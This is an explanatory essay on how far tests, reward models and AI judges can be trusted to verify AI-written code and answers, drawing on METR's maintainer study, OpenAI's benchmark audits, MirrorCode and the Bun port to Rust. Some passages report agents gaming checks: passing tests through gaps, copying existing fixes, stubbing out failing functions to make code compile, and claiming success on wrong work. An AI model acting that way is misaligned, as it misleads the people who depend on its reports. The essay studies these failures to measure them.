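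When a check gives a score, the user can adjust for differences in how often each model's wrong answers pass. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models. With the same passing score for both, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker model's under 16 of the reward models. The difference disappeared after he set a separate passing score for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no passing score to adjust.

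### A second test

Another response is to add a second test. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, passing it multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by 19 again. The odds rise from 19:9 to 361:9, so a candidate that passes both tests is right about 98% of the time. Of the original 100 candidates, about nine right ones and 0.2 wrong ones pass both. If 1% of candidates are right, one that passes two such tests is right about 78% of the time, and one that passes three is right about 99% of the time.

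Independence here means that a wrong candidate that passed the first test is no more likely than other wrong candidates to pass the second. Tests often aren't independent. If neither test includes negative numbers, for example, a program that fails only on negative numbers will pass both. If the second test passes half of the 4.5 wrong candidates that passed the first, a candidate that passes both is right 80% of the time instead of 98%. If it passes all of them, this falls to 67%, slightly lower than with one test, because the second test also rejects a few right candidates.

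Blind spots are especially likely when the same AI system writes both the program and the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write programs, kept wrong ones whose faults were hard to detect, and then had the models write tests for them. A model's tests caught 25% of the faults when it wrote them without seeing the faulty program, but only 14% when it wrote them after the program. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

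Even 25% is low, partly because the researchers had removed the obvious faults. But wrong candidates that pass a first test are also likely to have faults that are hard to detect. In the running example, if a second test caught 25% of these candidates and passed every right one, reliability would rise from 68% to 74%. If the test caught 14%, reliability would rise to only 71%.

Checking answers with a different model doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors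 even between two kinds of AI judge.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much information such checks lose. The errors of their ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the judges always err together. Ten judges therefore provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula treats *n* judges as equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.21) independent ones, which stays below 4.8 however many judges the user adds.

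If the false passes of the two tests in the running example had the same correlation, the second test would pass about a quarter of the wrong candidates that passed the first. Candidates that passed both tests would be right 89% of the time, a large improvement on the 68% for those that passed the first. But the share of wrong answers among candidates that passed both would be more than four times as high as with independent tests.

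Repeating a check can have almost no effect. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The chance of getting a right answer barely changed. But on difficult science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge. With 64 candidates per question, this added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate.

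### When the test rejects a right answer

False rejections also make a pass less reliable, because the odds that a passing candidate is right depend on the ratio *t*/*f*. Halving *t*, the share of right candidates that pass, lowers those odds as much as doubling *f*, the share of wrong candidates that pass. If the test in the running example passed only half of the right candidates, a passing candidate would be right 53% of the time.

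Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less of a problem than false passes, since the user can generate more candidates until a right one passes. This works if the test rejects right answers more or less at random. If it rejects every right answer to a task for the same reason, a user who keeps retrying until a candidate passes will end up with a wrong answer.

Flawed tests are common in coding benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. According to OpenAI's later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken because their tests are too strict or too weak, or their instructions are incomplete or misleading. In one task, the instructions showed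 one space at the start of a line but the hidden tests required two, so a program that followed the instructions failed.

With only one attempt, the user can't replace a rejected answer. Iyengar describes an agent that fixed 32.5% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified with one patch per fault. When an AI check filtered the patches, the figure fell to 25.1% because the check rejected some correct ones. The filter could still be worthwhile for a user who loses a lot from each wrong patch, since the score doesn't measure that loss.

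As models improve, a rejection becomes weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. At a 10% success rate, the test in the running example rejects 0.5 right candidates and 85.5 wrong ones out of 100, so a rejected candidate is almost certainly wrong. At a 98% success rate, it rejects 4.9 right candidates and 1.9 wrong ones, so a rejected candidate is right 72% of the time and the user should suspect the test first.

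*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and software tools, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the corrections, all the disputed answers turned out to be right.

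The team graded numerical answers that are hard to guess, so a wrong calculation was unlikely to pass by luck. But some of the specialists had used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so an agent could have made the same mistake as the answer key. Its wrong answer would then have matched the key, and the team would have had no reason to check it again.

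## What passing the tests leaves unchecked in software

The calculations so far assume that a candidate is either right or wrong. In software the standard is less clear, because a project's maintainers can refuse to merge a program that produces the right output for every input.

### What a test suite measures

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from faults that the developers of open-source Python projects have already repaired. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that an agent's patch must pass two sets of tests, which the agent doesn't see. The first set fails on the original program and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second set, the *regression tests*, passes on the original program and should still pass after the patch, which shows that the patch hasn't broken the features they cover.

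Behaviour that nobody wrote a test for goes unchecked. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audits 100 tasks from the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro with help from Anthropic's Claude. One task asks the agent to let people register with an invitation token and no email address. Both tests still supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one could pass. Weak tests like these were the most common problem in the audit. In another task, the original developers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and a patch had to reproduce that mistake to pass the tests.

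Maintainers also look for things that tests rarely cover. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark of 150 tasks that they built with maintainers of open-source projects. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Their benchmark asks whether a maintainer would merge a patch, and it grades six things:

- whether the patch solves the problem
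- whether it breaks anything that worked before
- whether it passes the project's build and formatting checks
- whether the agent's own tests detect the original fault
- whether it changes only what it needs to
- whether it follows the project's conventions and other developers can read it

One way to grade the agent's own tests is to run them on the original, faulty program. If they pass, they haven't detected the fault.

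One task was to write a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text, so no test of the program's output could catch the difference. But if somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had required that the function be used consistently before the change could be merged.

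### What maintainers think of patches that pass

In March 2026 METR compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of people who maintain the programs. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

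The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave a reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

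Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. The adjusted gap appeared on all three projects, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Under that standard, the agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

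The adjustment may be slightly unfair to the agents. The human patches were already part of the projects, so maintainers could have recognised some of them and accepted them more readily. The baseline would then be too high and the agents' adjusted scores too low.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the acceptance rate, although many patches that would once have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models. Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, points out in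 LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* that maintainers rarely complained of damage to other code.

The reason for a rejection matters a great deal to the user. Somebody can tidy up a clumsy patch in a few minutes, but a patch that leaves the fault in place may do damage before anyone notices. Maintainers would refuse half of the passing patches, which is compatible with the 80–85% reliability in the previous section because that figure covers only faulty behaviour.

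### How far the result carries

METR's study gives little reason to think that tests are becoming a worse guide, because its evidence on trends is much weaker than its evidence on the size of the gap. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, but with a standard error of 5.5 points this could be chance. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn the gap narrowed.

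METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

The agents had one attempt each, while human developers usually get comments and revise their work. METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The patches it studied came from runs by the research group Epoch AI, with a set-up that has since changed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that models did significantly better after an upgrade in February 2026.

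The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objects that METR didn't consistently test the companies' flagship models and missed a jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects such gaps to close fast. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his argument that AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a horizon of 8 minutes would grow to 50 minutes in eight to 16 months. But if the horizon measured by tests doubled just as quickly, it would still be about six times as long as the one based on maintainers' judgments, and anyone who relied on the tests would keep overestimating the agents by that factor.

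### Fifteen patches, none ready to merge

A smaller METR study from August 2025, *Research Update*, looked more closely at what passing patches lack. It used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks took the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR staff then examined 15 of its pull requests and found that none was ready to merge as it stood.

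Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, two had other quality problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. Apart from core faults, these problems were about as common in the patches that failed the tests, so passing was a sign that the code worked but very little evidence of its quality in other respects.

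The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the maintainers spent on the whole task. For all 15 patches, the average was 42 minutes. By these estimates, even a patch that isn't ready to merge could save time. However, METR calls the estimates very rough, and the staff made them with the finished human version to compare against, which a developer with a new task doesn't have.

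The projects were also unusually demanding, since they have hundreds of contributors and strict rules on documentation and style. A private script or a small company's internal tool may not need to follow such rules, so its tests would miss less that matters. METR took the tasks from its trial of developers' productivity, which a later section covers.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blinded review with late-2026 models, and the closest alternative is Cognition's benchmark. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks. By October Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on a revised version. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced larger tasks and stricter standards, on which Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

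A patch scores zero if it fails any condition the maintainer considers essential, and otherwise earns points for everything it gets right, so these scores are not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. Since no patch can score more than 100%, the share that meets the essential conditions is at least as high as the overall score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition publishes a separate pass rate. An AI model grades some of the criteria, and Cognition competes with several of the companies it ranks.

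Comparing these scores with results on benchmarks that only run tests doesn't isolate the effect of grading, because the tasks also differ. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scores 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1, but the gap could come from the tasks' difficulty as easily as from the grading. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, scores lower on the harder Terminal-Bench 4 (27.3%) than on FrontierCode 1.1 (50.0%). METR's comparison is more convincing because the tests and the maintainers judged the same patches.

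In records from real projects, the problem is that a merge doesn't always mean a reviewer approved the work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) finds that five projects merged 41% of pull requests from agents, mostly Devin, and 80% of those from people. Much of this 39-point gap arises because people can often merge their own work without anyone's approval. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the human ones, a gap of 18 points. Nearly all approved requests were merged, whoever wrote them.

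A merge also doesn't prove that the agent did good work unaided. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a manual study of 717 pull requests, warns that a merged request may depend heavily on human corrections and that a rejection may be unrelated to the agent's ability. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which many agent-written requests received no human review.

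### When the test becomes the target

The formula for the reliability of a pass uses a fixed false-pass rate. This is reasonable if every attempt starts afresh and the agent learns nothing from the tests, but not if the agent sees which tests failed and revises its work until they pass, or if a company trains a model to pass them. Both processes favour any program that passes, including those that pass only because the tests have a gap. If such programs are easier to find than correct ones, more revision or training will mostly produce them.

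In the running example, 9.5 correct candidates and 4.5 wrong ones pass out of 100, and 86 fail. Suppose the agent revises the 86 until they all pass, and 40 become correct while the other 46 only satisfy the tests. The user then has almost 50 correct programs instead of 9.5. But the chance that a passing candidate is correct has fallen from 68% to about 50%, so a user who trusts a pass as much as before will accept far more wrong programs.

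Agents can also pass the tests in SWE-Bench Pro by looking up an existing fix. The benchmark's tasks come from public projects, so the human solution is often available online or in the project's history. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) reports an audit by Naman Jain, a researcher at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Jain went through 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 working on the benchmark and found that it had retrieved an existing fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor deleted the project histories and cut off the internet, the model's score fell by 14 points.

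A copied fix repairs the fault and passes the same tests as an original one, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle a new fault that has no fix to copy. The score fell much less than it would have if the model had failed every task it had looked up, so the model could evidently solve many of them on its own. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had found similar copying by several models and dropped the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

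### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

A model can also copy from memory. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen its tasks in training. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

The audit described in the previous section covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required details of the code that the request didn't specify. For instance, one set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the request never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

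The other reason was *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the request for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting the request didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it got the setting from a later version of the program in its training data. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly measured how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data.

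The flawed tests make scores too low and contamination makes them too high, so a score of 80% could be too low or too high. The audit also raises a question about METR's assumption that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. METR checked failing patches for 27 tasks and found acceptable ones for only one task, but it hadn't chosen these patches at random. OpenAI found tests that reject working solutions in about 16% of the benchmark. If METR's sample contained many such tasks, the true gap is smaller than 24 points. This doesn't affect METR's finding that maintainers would refuse about half of the *passing* patches.

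OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, after a second audit. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were harder to spot than other flaws. According to OpenAI's audit, human engineers identified such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, but a review that relied more on AI agents did so in only 4.1%.

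### Misunderstood requests and silent failures

Benchmarks often report pass@10, the share of problems for which at least one of ten attempts passes the tests. Marc Brooker of Amazon Web Services argues in *It's time to be right* that this figure means little if the other nine attempts were "subtly and non-obviously wrong" in ways that matter.

Brooker wants benchmarks to record how serious failures are as well as how often they occur. Frequent harmless mistakes are acceptable in a one-off script, but only experts can use an agent that makes rare, serious ones, because finding such a mistake can take far more understanding than building the program did. He expects defects to limit the usefulness of agents more than lack of ability does. This hypothesis comes from long experience, and he offers no measurements.

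*Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026), from Turing, a company that sells data for training and evaluating AI, analyses 3,600 attempts at 45 hard tasks by ten combinations of models and agent software. After setting aside faults in the test equipment, Turing attributed 2,980 failures to the agents. In 98.2% of these, the agent delivered something usable in form but wrong in content. In 65.4%, the agent had run its own checks, concluded that they had passed and declared success.

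The agents' own checks and reports were almost useless as evidence:

| What the agent did | Successful attempts | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a check | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Claimed success | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| Expressed doubt or mentioned a gap | 7.1% | 3.7% |

By the odds calculation in the previous section, an agent's claim of success very slightly lowers the odds that its work is right, multiplying them by 80.6/84.3, or 0.96, while an expression of doubt nearly doubles them. The figures combine all ten agents, so this may be partly because the more capable agents are also readier to express doubt.

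Most of the failures began with how the agent handled the request. In 38.4% of them, it solved a different problem from the one in the instructions, and in 28.8% it left out a stated requirement. One task involved a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. The database records every deletion so that a machine that missed one can't bring the data back, but the agent never consulted those records. It reported that all 14 of its tests had passed five times in a row. None of them included a machine that had missed a deletion, and in the official test a deleted item reappeared. An agent that misunderstands a request will usually write tests based on the same misunderstanding, so rerunning them won't expose it.

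Turing chose the hardest tasks, and its reviewers had examined each one for a particular trap, so the mix of failures partly reflects the traps they selected. Turing also helped write the benchmark and sells the kind of data it says agents need. The figures show that silent failure is common on difficult tasks, but not how common it is in everyday work.

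## Work that can be checked cheaply

Maintainers can refuse a patch for reasons that no test covers, but some work has few such requirements. A formal proof only has to follow the rules of logic, and a copy of a program only has to behave like the original. Agents have completed some very large jobs of this sort at low cost.

### What makes a check cheap

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

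- People agree on what counts as a good solution.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions as better or worse instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's *verifier's law* states that the more of these properties a task has, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Models learn such tasks by making many attempts and adjusting towards those that score well, so a quick and accurate score gives them more to learn from.

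The evidence for the law is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and models have solved most of those benchmarks. But a benchmark without these properties would struggle to become popular, as Wei points out, so there are few measurements of progress on tasks that are hard to check. The law is plausible, but this evidence can't show that progress is proportional to verifiability.

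The properties also affect the cost of repeated attempts. Speed and scale lower the price of a check, *c*, and a check that tracks quality closely has fewer false passes and false rejections. Often somebody has to pay for this in advance, for instance by writing tests. If the preparation costs *s*, the average bill for one right answer becomes

*s* + (*a* + *c*) / *p*

Suppose each attempt costs $2 and has a 1% chance of success. If a person checks each one for $100, a right answer costs $10,200 on average. If the user instead spends $1,000 on an automatic check that costs almost nothing to run and never makes mistakes, the average cost falls to $1,200. A second task that can use the same check costs only $200.

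### Expensive checks, slow checks and matters of judgment

A task can be hard to check for several reasons. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) separates tasks that take few resources to check from those that take many, and sets aside artistic work because it has no objective standard. Some checks need few resources but a long wait. Marking a forecast about next year takes almost no work, but nobody can do it until next year.

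The table rates six tasks roughly on each of these scales. The essay and the diet are Wei's examples.

| Task | Check | Cost of a check | Wait | Do judges agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a given statement | Run a proof checker | Very low | Usually short | Yes |
| Copy of an existing command-line program | Compare its output with the original's | Low | Short | Yes, about the output |
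| Essay full of factual claims | Look up every claim | High, in working time | Hours or days | Mostly |
| New method for training a company's largest AI model | Train a large model with it | Very high, in computing | Weeks or months | Mostly |
| New diet | Follow the health of people who eat it | High | Years | Mostly |
| Poem | Read it | Low | Minutes | Often not |

Each obstacle limits repeated attempts differently. A company can pay for expensive checks if a right answer is valuable enough, and the price may fall as computing gets cheaper. When a check is slow, a user can still test many candidates at once, but ten rounds of revision take five years if each result takes six months. A user can read a hundred candidate poems in an afternoon and still have no answer that other readers would accept.

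*Benchmarking Real Work*, a LessWrong post, calls a task "fuzzy" if it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is not settled or because it is hard to tell whether someone has reached it. According to the post, long software projects contain more fuzzy work than the tests used to measure time horizons do.

Whether a check is practical can also depend on how good the candidates are. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes one research-reproduction task given to 12 models from a three-year period. The earliest models did so badly that no check could have usefully scored their work. From their attempts alone, the task would have looked impossible to verify, but the later models' attempts were good enough to check.

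### The test-and-repair loop

If an agent can run the check itself, it doesn't have to start again after every failure. It can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and run them again. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses this loop to explain why agents do so well on large software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check.

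Testing each part of a program and rewriting the parts that fail can make the whole program much more likely to be right. Suppose a program has 1,000 parts, the agent gets each part wrong 1% of the time, and one wrong part ruins the program. Without any checking, the chance that the whole program is right is 0.004%. If the tests expose 99% of the mistakes, and the agent rewrites a part whenever its test fails, the chance rises to about 90% with only about ten rewrites. If the tests expose only 90% of the mistakes, the chance is 36%.

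The calculation assumes that right parts always pass and that a failed test shows which part is wrong. Greenblatt sets similar conditions: good tests have to be fairly easy to write and run, the agent has to be able to see what needs fixing, and small repairs have to add up to a solution. Small repairs often do add up in software made of many separate pieces, but they are less likely to in programs that depend on clever algorithms or on many processes running at once, where a good overall design matters more. The tests can also contain mistakes, so he suggests having several AI systems write them or having the agent improve them as it goes.

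Greenblatt also distinguishes between tasks that an agent can check as it works and tasks that only the company training it can check, for example with an answer key that the agent never sees. By his account, agents are far better at the tasks they can check themselves, while the difference between tasks with a hidden answer key and tasks that nobody can easily check is much smaller. Wei's law is about training, but easy checks also help the agent while it works, and that second benefit may be the larger one.

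In March 2026 he estimated the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas at between a month and several years. That is roughly 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected about four times. The larger gap was one reason he shortened his forecasts of AI progress. He thinks the horizon at a 90% success rate is much shorter.

### Greenblatt's own trials

Greenblatt based the estimate partly on his own trials with agents. He gave them two software projects that he thought would take three to 30 person-years, with one or two hours of written guidance on goals and measures. The agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. One program matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but it lacked features and had bugs. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind.

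The code was low quality, which fits the earlier evidence that tests are a poor measure of how well a program is written. Greenblatt has since found ways to improve it, though he still expects some very poor patches. The agents also chose poor priorities and tended to stop before trying difficult improvements. He had to remind them which measures mattered, tell them to keep going and ask them to tidy their code, even though their instructions already included all of this. These lapses didn't ruin the work because the agents could keep improving the program. He thinks 15 minutes of human advice per day would have helped a lot.

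The same set-up did less well on an AI research problem that people had already worked on heavily. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They could measure their results, but they spent most of their time on small adjustments because they were poor at finding new ideas and deciding which to pursue. Being able to check easily whether an idea worked doesn't help an agent much if it has few good ideas to test.

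Greenblatt doesn't name the projects, so others can't repeat the trials, and he estimated the human working times himself. But tests on more ordinary work also suggest that agents have trouble without a clear check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although the two models in the title lead its index of AI capabilities.

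### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a public benchmark developed with METR, provides firmer evidence about very large tasks. Agents must rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the original code. The programs include data tools, compression software and interpreters, which run code written in a particular programming language.

The agent must write its own version of a program. It gets the documentation and some of the tests, and it can run the original on any input to see its output. Its version must print exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden ones, which make up 34% of the total on average. An agent that only stored the right outputs for the visible tests would fail the hidden ones. Epoch AI also scores the new program on a separate system where the original is absent, so the agent can't pass by calling the original. When the researchers told an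 agent to cheat, it didn't succeed.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt *gotree*, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The run took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, the run cost between about 40 cents and $3 for each hour of human work. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for editing dates. The benchmark requires every test to pass, so even these versions don't count as solved.

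The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that when the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI now ranks models on only the 15 medium and large programs and gives them a different budget, so current leaderboard scores aren't comparable with these.

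Failed attempts still usually passed at least 90% of the tests. A user with the same tests would know roughly how far each program was from working, and a person or a stronger model could continue working on it. That makes these failures much more useful than wrong answers that look right.

The programs are open source, so the models had probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for signs that a model had memorised a program. Agents rebuilt several programs for which it found no such signs, and failed on some for which it did. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, but it may have raised the scores.

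MirrorCode also gives agents an unusually good way to check their work. They can run the original program on any input and get the right output with almost no effort. A developer who wants a new program has no original to compare it with and must first work out what it should do. Copying existing software is also one of the tasks Greenblatt found agents especially good at.

### Porting Bun to Rust

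In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that translating its 535,496 lines of Zig without them would have taken three engineers about a year. The agents, up to 64 copies of Claude at once, took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

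The Rust compiler was the first of several checks that worked together. It rejects many memory-handling mistakes that the Zig compiler allows and that had caused many of Bun's crashes. Once the agents had translated all the files, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a list of things to fix.

Other copies of Claude reviewed the changes. Each reviewer saw only the new code, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and was told to look for reasons the code was wrong. In one case, the code compiled but released a piece of memory immediately after handing it to another component that would need it later. A reviewer noticed the mistake.

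The most important check was Bun's own test suite. It is written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. On one version of Linux, it contains 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after every test passed on all six supported platforms.

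The agents sometimes satisfied a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He changed their instructions, and before merging he confirmed that the tests were running. He also read much of the new code next to the old and watched the agents for most of the 11 days. Even if all of that time counts as checking, it was only about 2% of the time he estimated the job would take by hand.

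The tests missed some faults. By July the team knew of 19 that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside one kind of internal check, while the Rust equivalent leaves it out of the released version. One such check contained a step that the program needed, so a feature for updating web pages during development worked in the developers' test version but broke in the released version.

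Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why anyone should trust the test suite to check a million lines of unreviewed code when it had failed to catch so many bugs in the old version. Sumner's own figures partly support this objection. The new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release, so either the suite had missed them or the team had left them unfixed.

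However, a translation has an easier standard to meet than a new program, since it only has to be as good as the original. A test suite can show that two versions behave alike in most situations even if it misses bugs they share. The compiler also catches some faults that the tests would miss, although about 4% of the Rust code is in sections where it can't guarantee memory safety. Calling the code "unreviewed" is also too strong, because AI reviewers examined all of it and Sumner read a good deal of it. The objection would be stronger if the agents had been adding new features, which can't be checked against the old tests or the old code.

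The team kept checking the code after the merge, with 11 rounds of AI security review and 100 billion automatically generated test inputs for Bun's parsers, which read files and code. The $165,000 covers only the work before the merge. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of Rust files in the copy on his computer. According to Sumner, hardly any users noticed the change.

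### A counterexample that anyone can check

Mathematics has the clearest cases of answers that are hard to find and easy to check. The *Jacobian conjecture* is about maps that turn a list of *n* complex numbers into another list of *n*, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible, so no two inputs give the same output.

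On July 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. He did so in a very casual social media post, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts. The map takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and returns these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
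- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Two different inputs also give the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). One is (0, 0, −1/4), because every term containing *x* or *y* vanishes. The other is (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here *xy* is −3/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map therefore isn't reversible, and the conjecture is false.

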